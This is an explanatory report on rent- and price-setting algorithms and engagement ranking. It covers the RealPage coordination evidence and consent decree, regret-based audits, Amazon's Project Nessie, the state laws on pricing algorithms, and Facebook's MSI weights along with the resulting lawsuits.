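For 2009 to 2017, joint profit maximization fitted the prices set by users of the same product better than separate maximization did. The test scores were 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO, where anything above 1.96 is statistically significant. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. After the merger, the score for full coordination among all of RealPage's customers was 1.48, which is inconclusive. RealPage says it kept the two systems separate. The evidence of coordination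 within each product is more convincing because it didn't extend across products, whereas a general flaw in the demand model would probably have made all the landlords look coordinated.

The difference in markup between the two theories averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019, up from about $14 in 2009. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion a year, which does not match their monthly figure. The $25 is the difference between two calculated markups, not an observed rent increase. In the example above, changing the elasticity from 3.26 to 3.1 produced a difference almost as large.

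### Other estimates and RealPage's reply

In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), White House economists calculated that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used a RealPage algorithm, and tried to estimate the effect of coordination separately from any benefits of the software. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper (4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for the whole market), so the estimate is not an independent check on that paper. The appendix interpolates linearly between the two values according to how many apartments use the software.

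The estimated rent increase depends heavily on the method. In a simplified calculation where a quarter of apartments use the software, the straight line gives an elasticity of about 4.08. With costs unchanged, the markup formula then raises a $1,500 rent by about $73, nearly three times Calder-Wang and Kim's figure. Their elasticities also changed substantially, from 4.79 and 1.93 to 3.26 and 1.30 in the 2026 version. The evidence that landlords' rents were coordinated seems stronger than any particular estimate of how much the coordination cost tenants.

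Researchers also have to rule out innocent explanations. A landlord who expects stronger demand next month may hold out for a higher rent and accept a vacancy in the meantime, which can look like coordination in yearly data. Calder-Wang and Kim think a model without such waiting is accurate enough for apartments because leases are long. Landlords who pool their data may also set different rents simply because they know more, even if each is still maximizing its own profit. This effect is harder to separate from collusion, and *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to do so.

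In a public account that Calder-Wang and Kim quote, RealPage says a building's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents" to its software. It says it uses anonymized rent data from many sources to estimate how sensitive demand is to price, and that landlords are free to ignore its recommendations. Managers reportedly accept them 80 to 90% of the time. RealPage's description would fit software that uses either the elasticity of demand for a single building or the much lower elasticity for all its customers' buildings together. The software would recommend competitive rents in the first case and rents closer to a cartel's in the second.

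### Auditing a seller's own records

The log that Hartline and colleagues want pricing programs to keep would also spare regulators from reading the code, which takes expensive experts, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. Their audit tests for low regret, which has two versions:

- *Best-in-hindsight regret* compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the same period.
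- *Calibrated regret* takes each price the seller used and asks whether some other price would have earned more on exactly those occasions. It adds up the possible gains and divides by the number of rounds.

Suppose a kiosk buys umbrellas for $2 and can charge $4, $6 or $8. Over ten days, five are dry and five are wet. The kiosk and its rival both charge $4 on dry days and $8 on wet ones. The table gives the kiosk's daily sales and profit at each price if the rival's prices stay the same.

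| | $4 | $6 | $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 12 sold, $24 | 3 sold, $12 | 0 sold, $0 |
| Wet day | 20 sold, $40 | 16 sold, $64 | 10 sold, $60 |

The kiosk earns 5 × $24 + 5 × $60 = $420. The best single price is $6, which would have earned 5 × $12 + 5 × $64 = $380. Its best-in-hindsight regret is therefore (380 − 420) ÷ 10 = −$4 a day, which doesn't indicate a problem. But the kiosk could have earned $4 more on each wet day by charging $6 instead of $8, while on dry days it already charged the best price. Its calibrated regret is therefore 5 × $4 ÷ 10 = $2 a day. Best-in-hindsight regret misses the problem because the kiosk gains more by adjusting its price to the weather than it loses by charging $8 on wet days.

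The owner might reply that the rival would have matched a cut to $6, leaving both worse off. The audit is designed to detect sellers keeping prices high to avoid a price war, so it excludes this defence.

A real auditor doesn't have the table, because the kiosk's records only show sales at the price it charged. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the software to choose prices partly at random and to record the probability of each. Suppose the software has a 10% chance of charging $6 on a wet day. If it charges $6 and the kiosk sells 16 umbrellas, the auditor divides 16 by 10% and counts 160 sales at $6. If it charges another price, the auditor counts zero. Over many wet days, the counts average 16, which is the correct figure.

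The auditor may not know the seller's costs either, so it calculates the regret at every cost in a plausible range, takes the lowest result and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the regulator's target. With enough data, a seller will almost certainly pass if its true regret is within the target, and almost certainly fail if its regret is at least twice the target at every plausible cost. With a target of 75 cents and a known cost of $2, the kiosk would fail, because its regret of $2 is above the limit of $1.50.

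"Enough data" is a serious condition. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

*T* = 2 × ln(2*k*²/*α*) × (*k* × *P*/*r*)² × (1/*π* + 1)²

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *P* the highest price, *r* the target, *π* the smallest probability the software gives any price and *α* the accepted chance of error. The formula counts at most one sale per round. With three prices, a target of 5% of the highest price, a minimum probability of 10% and a 5% chance of error, *T* is about 5.1 million. That is 585 years of hourly prices. Fewer rounds might do in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method suits busy online markets best. The random prices are costly too. A seller that would otherwise stick to one price would have to choose at random 30% of the time to give each of three prices a 10% chance.

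### The 2025 version, and how a colluding seller can pass

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that every price have a chance of being chosen. If the software never charges a certain price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the records allow. Suppose the kiosk sometimes charges $4 on wet days but never $6. A higher price should not increase sales, so the auditor assumes the kiosk would sell 20 umbrellas at $6, the same number as at $4. The estimated profit at $6 would then be $80 a day, while the true profit is $64. They call the result *pessimistic regret*. It lets more sellers take the audit, but a competitive seller can still fail for lack of evidence.

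The audit would catch the coin-tossing seller from the earlier example, which earned $2 a day against a rival charging $9. It could have earned $8 a day by charging $8, so its regret is $6 a day.

The audit's weak point is costs, because high prices look competitive if the seller might have high costs. If the auditor thinks the umbrellas might cost $3 each, the kiosk's wet-day profit would be $50 at a price of $8 and $48 at $6, and $4 would still be the best price on dry days. The kiosk's regret would then fall to zero, and it would pass.

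Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated its regret at about 0.012, but at an assumed cost of 0.3 the estimate fell to about 0.003. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was possible, even though the software had the correct cost throughout. Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators would sometimes have to investigate costs separately, and this reduces the appeal of an audit that needs only a log.

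The audit can also fail sellers who are merely incompetent. The mug shop that charged $14.50 because of a bad sales estimate would fail if the auditor knew that its mugs cost $4. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this very unfair, since good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

### From prices back to the objective

Price records can establish that prices rose after sellers adopted software, and sometimes that coordination is the most likely reason. They are much less informative about what anyone programmed the software to do. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways in which rents could come to look as if someone had maximized the landlords' joint profit:

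- Engineers may have written joint profit into the software.
- Separate programs may have learned to avoid competing, as in the simulations.
- The software may treat each building as if it had no rivals.
- It may underestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent, because landlords tend to raise rents when demand is strong and the apartments fill anyway.
- It may test price changes on many buildings at once, and so measure the sensitivity of the whole group.

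Only the first of these requires an objective function that includes other landlords' profits. The others could all come from software coded to maximize one landlord's profit, and in the last two the error is in how it estimates demand. The software's objective can't be inferred from the supplier's incentives either, because a supplier might want to recommend competitive rents to attract customers, as Harrington has argued, or coordinated ones to keep the customers it has.

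The regret audit does not test for intent. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller whose software is chosen by coin toss to be either a collusive program or a competitive one. If the competitive program runs, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin toss. That rule may be sensible for protecting customers, but a court deciding whether landlords agreed to coordinate needs to know what they and their supplier intended. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest using their test to help justify an investigation, in which an authority could demand the algorithm itself.

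## Company documents and court orders in pricing cases

An authority that brings a lawsuit can demand evidence that rent records don't contain, such as sales presentations, sworn testimony and the software itself. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They relied mainly on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain competition. They alleged that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share confidential data and to align rents by using the software as RealPage designed it. They also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, where the company put its own share at 80% or more.

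### How the software arrived at a rent

Landlords who used YieldStar or its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), supplied RealPage with data that it updated every night. According to the amended complaint, printed in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the data included the rent on each apartment after discounts, the length and status of the lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage combined data from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. Its third product, LRO, relied mainly on information that landlords entered about their competitors.

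The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement to the court, describes the parts of AIRM. Roughly, they fit together like this:

1. A model called AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. Two others, AI Supply I and II, predict how likely a tenant is to renew an expiring lease, before and after the landlord has approved a renewal offer.
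2. The software combines these predictions with other inputs to estimate supply and demand for each *floor plan*, a group of similar apartments in one building. It also sets a target number of leases.
3. A *market response curve* represents how demand for the floor plan changes with the rent. If the building has too little history, the software borrows data from another one.
4. Competitors' rents supply a range for the market, with a floor and a ceiling.
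5. The software recommends a rent, after applying rules called *guardrails* that can override the models.
6. The property manager accepts or rejects the recommendation, unless an auto-accept setting has already approved it.

The guardrails can raise rents even if every prediction is accurate. According to the government, AIRM and YieldStar did not recommend rents below the market floor but could recommend rents above the ceiling. Suppose the market range is $1,400 to $1,800, and the models calculate $1,300 for half of the buildings and $1,900 for the other half. The software would recommend $1,400 and $1,900, for an average of $1,650, which is $50 above the models' average.

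The target number of leases also affects the rent. Suppose a landlord has ten identical apartments and can find 18 − *p*/200 tenants at a monthly rent of *p* dollars. A rent of $1,600 fills all ten and brings in $16,000, while $1,800 fills nine and brings in $16,200. Software that lowered its target from ten leases to nine could recommend $200 more and leave an apartment empty. This raises revenue only because the tenants in the example are not very sensitive to rent. If they left as readily as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate for a single building, holding an apartment back would reduce the landlord's revenue.

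### What the company's own words can prove

Much of the complaint's force comes from quotations. RealPage told landlords that its tool ensured they were "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", even in a falling market. A RealPage vice president saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding" and expected that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". The company also used the phrase "a rising tide raises all ships".

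These statements are good evidence of a stated purpose, and the vice president's remarks are hard to read as a description of ordinary competition. But the statements are weaker evidence of what the engineers coded. The Department of Justice explains in the impact statement that RealPage and landlords used the rising-tide phrase to mean that recommended rents would move in a "similar manner" to the top and bottom of the market. A program that followed the market both up and down would also fit that description. RealPage's sales pitch also promised that clients would outperform their competitors by 2–7%, which is a reason to buy the software for competitive advantage.

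Some of the quotations are less relevant than they appear. The landlord who wrote "That's classic price fixing" was discussing a different RealPage product. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, reports that, according to prosecutors, another landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure doesn't show how much the software contributed without a comparison to similar buildings that didn't use the software, where rents might also have risen.

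The evidence about data sharing is more specific. A revenue management director at Greystar, the largest US landlord, testified that she understood Greystar and competing landlords had agreed to share their data, which RealPage combined in a single pool. RealPage also told a landlord that competitors' data could identify days when "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". This statement comes closest to showing what the shared data did, because the software's objective could be the same in both cases. The software recommends the extra $40 because it has more data about competitors.

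The documents therefore help show whether landlords knew they were pooling information, which the rent records could not establish. They do not show whether RealPage programmed its software to maximize the landlords' joint profit or whether coordination arose in one of the other ways Calder-Wang and Kim list. The government did not have to determine which, because it based its case on agreements to share data and use common software. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true, because RealPage settled with the Justice Department without admitting wrongdoing.

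### The consent decree

On 24 November 2025, the parties filed the settlement as a *consent decree*, which becomes a binding order when a court enters it. Its text, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), distinguishes *model training*, in which RealPage analyses data to create or adjust a model, from *runtime operation*, in which the finished software recommends a rent for a particular building.

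At runtime, RealPage must not use confidential data from other owners' buildings. It can use the landlord's own data and information readily accessible to the public, such as advertised rents. But if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage can use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It can't use the same borrowed data for competing buildings in one area. The decree also bars RealPage from surveying landlords for confidential information to use in its recommendations, though it may still make limited use of surveys from before the end of September 2024.

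The rules for training are looser. RealPage can train models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. Twelve months is the most common lease length in the US, and only about 7% of leases are longer. To make the rule workable, the decree treats any database copy at least 16 months old as free of active leases. Even when rent data are old enough, RealPage can use them to train only one model, AI Supply II, which needs past renewal offers to predict whether a tenant will accept a new one. RealPage can't use those data to calculate a market rent.

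A model trained on competitors' confidential data also must not identify geographic effects for any area smaller than the whole country, although AIRM's three existing models may identify effects by state. The Department of Justice reasons that states tend to be larger than the local rental markets in the complaint, so a model that identifies effects only for Texas as a whole should be of little use for coordinating rents in one part of Dallas. RealPage has to retrain any model that breaks these rules.

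The decree then turns to the features that could push rents up or discourage landlords from deciding for themselves.

| Feature | Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Market floor and ceiling | Recommendations could go above the range but not below it | Landlords can let them go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling |
| Limit on daily changes | The limit could favour increases | The same percentage applies to increases and decreases, and the landlord sets it |
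| Auto-accept | Landlords could hand their pricing decisions to RealPage | Each landlord sets its own limits |
| Target number of leases | Lowering the target raises the rent | The software can only round the target to a whole number |
| Pricing after a floor plan reaches its target | The software could rely on competitors' data | It can use only the building's own information |
| Rejecting a recommendation | Rejecting took more effort than accepting | RealPage must not obstruct rejections or reward acceptance |

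If the landlord in the guardrail example allows a margin of 5%, recommendations can range from $1,330 to $1,890. The average falls from $1,650 to $1,610, still slightly above the models' $1,600 because 5% of the ceiling is more than 5% of the floor.

A monitor chosen by the Justice Department, approved by the court and paid by RealPage will check compliance with the decree for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The government can also demand documents explaining how RealPage trains its software and how the software sets prices, and can inspect the code along with a plain-language description of its steps. The decree lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

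None of these terms specifies what RealPage's software may maximize. The closest is the rule about target leases, which constrains revenue maximization. If ten apartments are available, the software can't aim to lease only nine to bring in more money. Otherwise, a program that seeks the highest possible profit for each landlord can comply fully, as long as its data and features are permitted. An inspector who read the objective in the code would find no rule in the decree to check it against, unless the formula used competitors' confidential data.

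Regulating inputs is practical because an inspector can trace which database a program reads much more easily than they can predict what it will learn. But the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues tested used nothing that the runtime rule would prohibit. Their only information about a rival was its past price, which for apartments would often be public. The decree also does not stop the software from testing rent increases on several competing buildings at once, which Calder-Wang and Kim list as one way that rents can come to look coordinated. Nobody has shown that RealPage's revised products do either of these things, but the data restrictions alone can't rule them out.

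### Critics and RealPage on how much would change

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that supports strong enforcement, accepts the decree's aims but doubts that it will stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. It imagines RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a market. Each landlord knows that competitors probably received similar advice, so each can safely raise rents by 10%. Rents rise without anyone using confidential data. A competitive landlord might still undercut the others to fill its building, so the example depends on landlords expecting one another not to do this. But the decree does not prohibit recommendations above the market level.

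The institute also found problems in the definitions. The decree calls a building that receives recommendations a "Subject Property" and one with a different owner an "Unaffiliated Property". Suppose landlords A and B are both clients. On the natural reading, B's building is unaffiliated when the software prices A's, so the software can't use B's confidential data. But if "Subject Property" covers all clients' buildings together, B's might not count as unaffiliated, and RealPage could go on using data from its whole client base. The institute concedes that other parts of the text support the stricter reading. The Justice Department's explanation supports it too, so courts are more likely to adopt it. But the institute worries that a company has every reason to argue for the looser one, and it cites the department's long struggle to enforce a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster.

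A more serious gap is that the decree's definition of competitors' protected data excludes information that a landlord enters about a rival. A landlord could therefore collect data on a neighbour's future vacancies and have the software use it to set its own rents, although RealPage could not pass the data to other clients. The American Antitrust Institute believes that RealPage could also train models on such data, but the training rule in the Department of Justice's text prohibits that.

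Common Dreams reports that Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, another advocacy group, called the settlement a "total farce" and objected that landlords can fix prices with public data too. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman denied wrongdoing in a company statement and said the decree would "bless the legality" of changes that RealPage described as "already made or planned". The company also said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The decree includes no financial penalty. Critics and the company disagree about whether the old product was harmful, but they largely agree that the settlement did not require RealPage to rebuild its business.

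The Justice Department received eight public comments on the RealPage decree and stood by it (*United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). Judges reviewing such settlements consider only whether the settlement is within the public interest, not whether a better one was possible. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

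The RealPage decree has already become a standard for other defendants. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, agreed in July 2026 to stop using any outside product trained on other landlords' confidential data, however old. But the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge permits any product that satisfies the RealPage decree, so the company can avoid the stricter training rule by buying from RealPage.

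### The claims that remain

Starting in late 2022, renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*), and covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. That is less than four months of the nationwide markup difference that Calder-Wang and Kim calculated for 2019. The fund doesn't measure the harm, however, because the amount was negotiated and the defendants who settled deny wrongdoing.

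Nine of the ten states in the amended complaint are still suing RealPage. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that the states asked the court to reject the company's argument that its federal settlement had made their claims moot. The court refused to dismiss the case around the start of October 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The states have settled with two landlords, LivCor and Greystar, for $7 million each. A trial of the remaining claims could test RealPage's documents in a way the federal settlement did not.

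The District of Columbia has a separate case in its local court. It agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a jury was due to start hearing the rest of the case on 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date.

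### Project Nessie and the prediction that rivals will follow

In the RealPage case, competitors shared a supplier. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Justice Department, has accused Amazon of raising prices with an algorithm that no competitor used or had agreed to. The lawsuit, which the FTC and a group of states filed in September 2023, also concerns Amazon's treatment of sellers and its product ranking.

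Amazon internally called the algorithm Project Nessie. According to the FTC's complaint, it identified products whose prices other online shops were likely to raise if Amazon did. Amazon would raise the price and, if the others followed, keep it there. The FTC says this brought Amazon more than $1 billion. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when the public was paying more attention, and that in 2022 an executive raised the possibility of using it again.

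A hypothetical example shows why such a prediction is valuable. Suppose a kettle costs Amazon $15 and sells 100 units a day at $20, for a daily profit of $500. At $22, Amazon sells 95 a day and earns $665 if rivals also raise their prices, but sells 50 and earns $350 if they don't. If Amazon keeps a successful increase for 30 days and withdraws a failed one after one day, a success gains 30 × $165 = $4,950 and a failure loses $150. The increase is worth trying if the chance that rivals follow is more than about 3%, and good predictions let Amazon avoid most of the failures.

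Amazon's objective in this example is its own profit, as it would be for any shop. The FTC objects to how Amazon allegedly pursued it, by looking for products whose prices it could raise without losing sales to competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act is hard to apply because it covers agreements, and there was none here. The FTC instead relies on its power to prohibit "unfair methods of competition", which can cover conduct by a single company.

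Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterized Nessie. It says the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it abandoned the tool years ago because it did not work as intended. This explanation is plausible. If two shops automatically match each other's discounts, one has to raise its price first to stop the decline, and it would want to know whether the other will follow. A program that predicts this could serve either the purpose Amazon describes or the one the FTC alleges.

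Records of which products Nessie selected would help decide between the two accounts. If Amazon is right, the program should mostly have chosen products whose prices had fallen unusually low and stopped once they recovered, whereas the FTC's account implies that it raised prices that were already profitable. The company's messages could also help, but the FTC alleges that executives used an app that automatically deleted some of them. Amazon denies that this was an attempt to hide evidence. Judge John Chun refused in 2024 to dismiss the federal claims, and the court has scheduled a non-jury trial for February 2027.

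### When shared software was not enough

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas Strip casino hotels and Cendyn, which supplied software that recommended room rates. The guests first alleged that the hotels had conspired through Cendyn. The trial court rejected this claim, partly because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over about ten years and could ignore its recommendations. On appeal, the guests argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained competition.

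The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against the hotel guests in August 2025. It treated the software licences as ordinary purchases that help a business operate. A hotel that buys better pricing software may charge more, just as it may after hiring a better manager, but the purchase doesn't by itself limit the hotel's freedom to compete. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or that the licences obliged the hotels to accept its rates.

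Those two missing facts account for most of the difference from the RealPage case. The software in both cases recommended prices that were supposed to make its users more money, so the courts could not have determined from the objective which arrangement was lawful. The Ninth Circuit decided the case on the allegations alone, before anyone had examined the software or its effects in court, so it did not find that room rates were competitive. The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the guests' appeal, maintains that competitors can harm competition by following common pricing rules even if they share no data.

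### State laws on pricing algorithms

California and New York enacted laws in October 2025 that focus on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a *common pricing algorithm* as a method, used by two or more people, that uses competitors' data to recommend or influence a price or another commercial term. The data does not have to be confidential.

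Using such an algorithm is legal in itself, but it becomes illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust statute, because plaintiffs must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible but no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A companion law, Senate Bill 763, raised the penalties. The hotel guests in *Gibson* would probably still have struggled under this law, since they had dropped their claim of a conspiracy between the hotels, and the hotels were free to reject the recommended rates.

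New York's law covers only residential rents but is stricter. It prohibits software that collects information from several landlords, analyses it with an algorithm and recommends rents, lease terms or occupancy levels to them. It also applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow such recommendations. The law applies whether or not the data are public (Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*), so a product could satisfy the federal decree and still be illegal in New York.

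| | Competitors' public data | Competitors' confidential data | Must there be an agreement or coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage decree | Allowed | Banned at runtime, with exceptions; old data allowed in training | No, the order binds RealPage directly |
| California | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| New York (rents) | Covered | Covered | The law treats the software's coordinating role as facilitating one |

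The decree and the two laws all leave landlords and their software free to maximize profit. New York's law comes closest to the critics' position because it applies even when competitors' rents are available online. It may therefore also prohibit software that merely helps a small landlord keep up with the market. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that recommendations based on public information are speech protected by the First Amendment. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have also moved to restrict rent-setting algorithms, according to ProPublica.

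A separate New York law, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, applies to sellers that use a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. They must display a notice that an algorithm set the price using that data. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's First Amendment challenge to the law. The notice discloses one of the algorithm's inputs, but its wording is the same whether a shop uses the data to offer discounts or to find the highest price each customer will accept.

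## Company documents about engagement ranking in United States lawsuits

RealPage's documents contained a lot about landlords' data but little about what its software maximized. The documents that have come out about social media feeds show more about what the ranking software maximizes. Facebook's documents include the weights in its ranking metric, some of the reasons for choosing them, and an account of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refusing to extend a safety change if it lowered the metric.

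### Facebook's points system, 2018 to 2020

Many of these documents became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager whose lawyers passed them to Congress. They begin with a decline in users' comments, likes and reshares through 2017. According to Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), the company feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. At the end of 2017, it decided to rebuild the feed around meaningful social interactions, or MSI.

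Staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each interaction should earn. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write. From the start, the weights therefore served both to reflect what people valued and to keep them posting.

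The final weights for the first half of 2018 appear below. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

| Interaction | Points | Points between strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.3 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 9 |

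A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "You are a complete idiot" would qualify, and from a stranger it would earn 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value, because these weights were the same for insults and kind remarks. Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for event replies, so the leaked papers probably contain more than one version of the formula.

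Zuckerberg told the public that the change would strengthen relationships and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The internal papers don't contradict that forecast, but they add another motive, which was to reverse the fall in engagement. In August 2018 tests cited by Hagey and Horwitz, time on the platform fell, comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. But a November 2019 research note cited by Metz reports that people spent more time looking at their feeds. The two may have measured different things, though an outsider can't easily tell.

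Facebook had early warnings about its engagement ranking. It surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but a Facebook researcher looked into his complaint and found that links with more negative comments also got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for other popular publishers. One Polish party estimated that the algorithm had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. This is weaker evidence, since a party has an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own tone.

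Data scientists eventually focused on a part of the formula called *downstream MSI*, which raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. Stepanov wrote in a memo about the meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

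That sentence is more informative than the table of weights because it describes how the company would trade one aim against another. Outside a few sensitive areas, safety changes could go ahead if they barely reduced MSI. The sentence is only Stepanov's summary of a conversation, though colleagues had to act on it.

MSI may not have been the final goal either. When staff found in April 2018 that relying on it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, they turned to recommended videos to make up the loss, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the staff in charge of ranking decided that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic" for getting people to visit more often, which suggests that the team's goal was closer to the number of visits. An inspector with only the ranking code would have found the MSI weights but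 not this evidence of what the team wanted.

The papers also show that Facebook staff chose one ranking weight partly because it was easier to defend publicly. Facebook had already cut the weight of the angry reaction to 1.5 points when staff proposed in July 2020 to cut it further. They chose zero over 0.5 after asking the communications department which figure was "more externally defendable". Facebook planned to apply the change that October.

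In its defence, Facebook said that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had counted likes, comments and shares before, and that it had tested several versions and kept revising the formula. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. Both points are reasonable. Because of the revisions, the 2018 weights are also a poor guide to what Meta, as the company is now called, maximizes today.

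### Two verdicts in March 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to blame for a 20-year-old woman's depression and anxiety and ordered them to pay her $6 million. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Half of the money is punitive damages, and Meta owes 70% of the total. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), this was a test case for about 2,000 other lawsuits.

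The woman's lawyers showed the jury Meta documents about attracting children. One said that to "win big with teens" the company "must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be 13. These documents are good evidence of what Meta knew and its business aims, but not of a ranking formula, because a company could pursue the same young users with a chronological feed.

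The law may explain some of that emphasis. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 says that online services are not legally responsible for what their users post, so the lawyers attacked the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Autoplay works the same way whatever the video contains, but ranking is harder to separate from the posts it selects. Platforms also argue that the First Amendment protects their choices about how to arrange posts. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to avoid building a case around the objective function, even when it is what they most object to.

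The companies' main factual defence was about causation. They said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, and pointed to medical records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury had to decide whether the woman's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. Internal documents do little to settle these questions, because a memo about winning back 11-year-olds can't show how Instagram affected a particular child. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

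A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of Instagram and Facebook, in a case about child predators. Internal documents are more useful for this kind of claim, because the court compares what a company told the public with what its staff knew. But the case concerned how safe the platforms were for children, and a company can mislead people about that regardless of what its feed maximizes.

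### What Meta and TikTok agreed to change

Four states put Meta on trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, alleging that it had designed its platforms to drive compulsive use by children and had lied about the risks. They sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies accept similar changes (MLex, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

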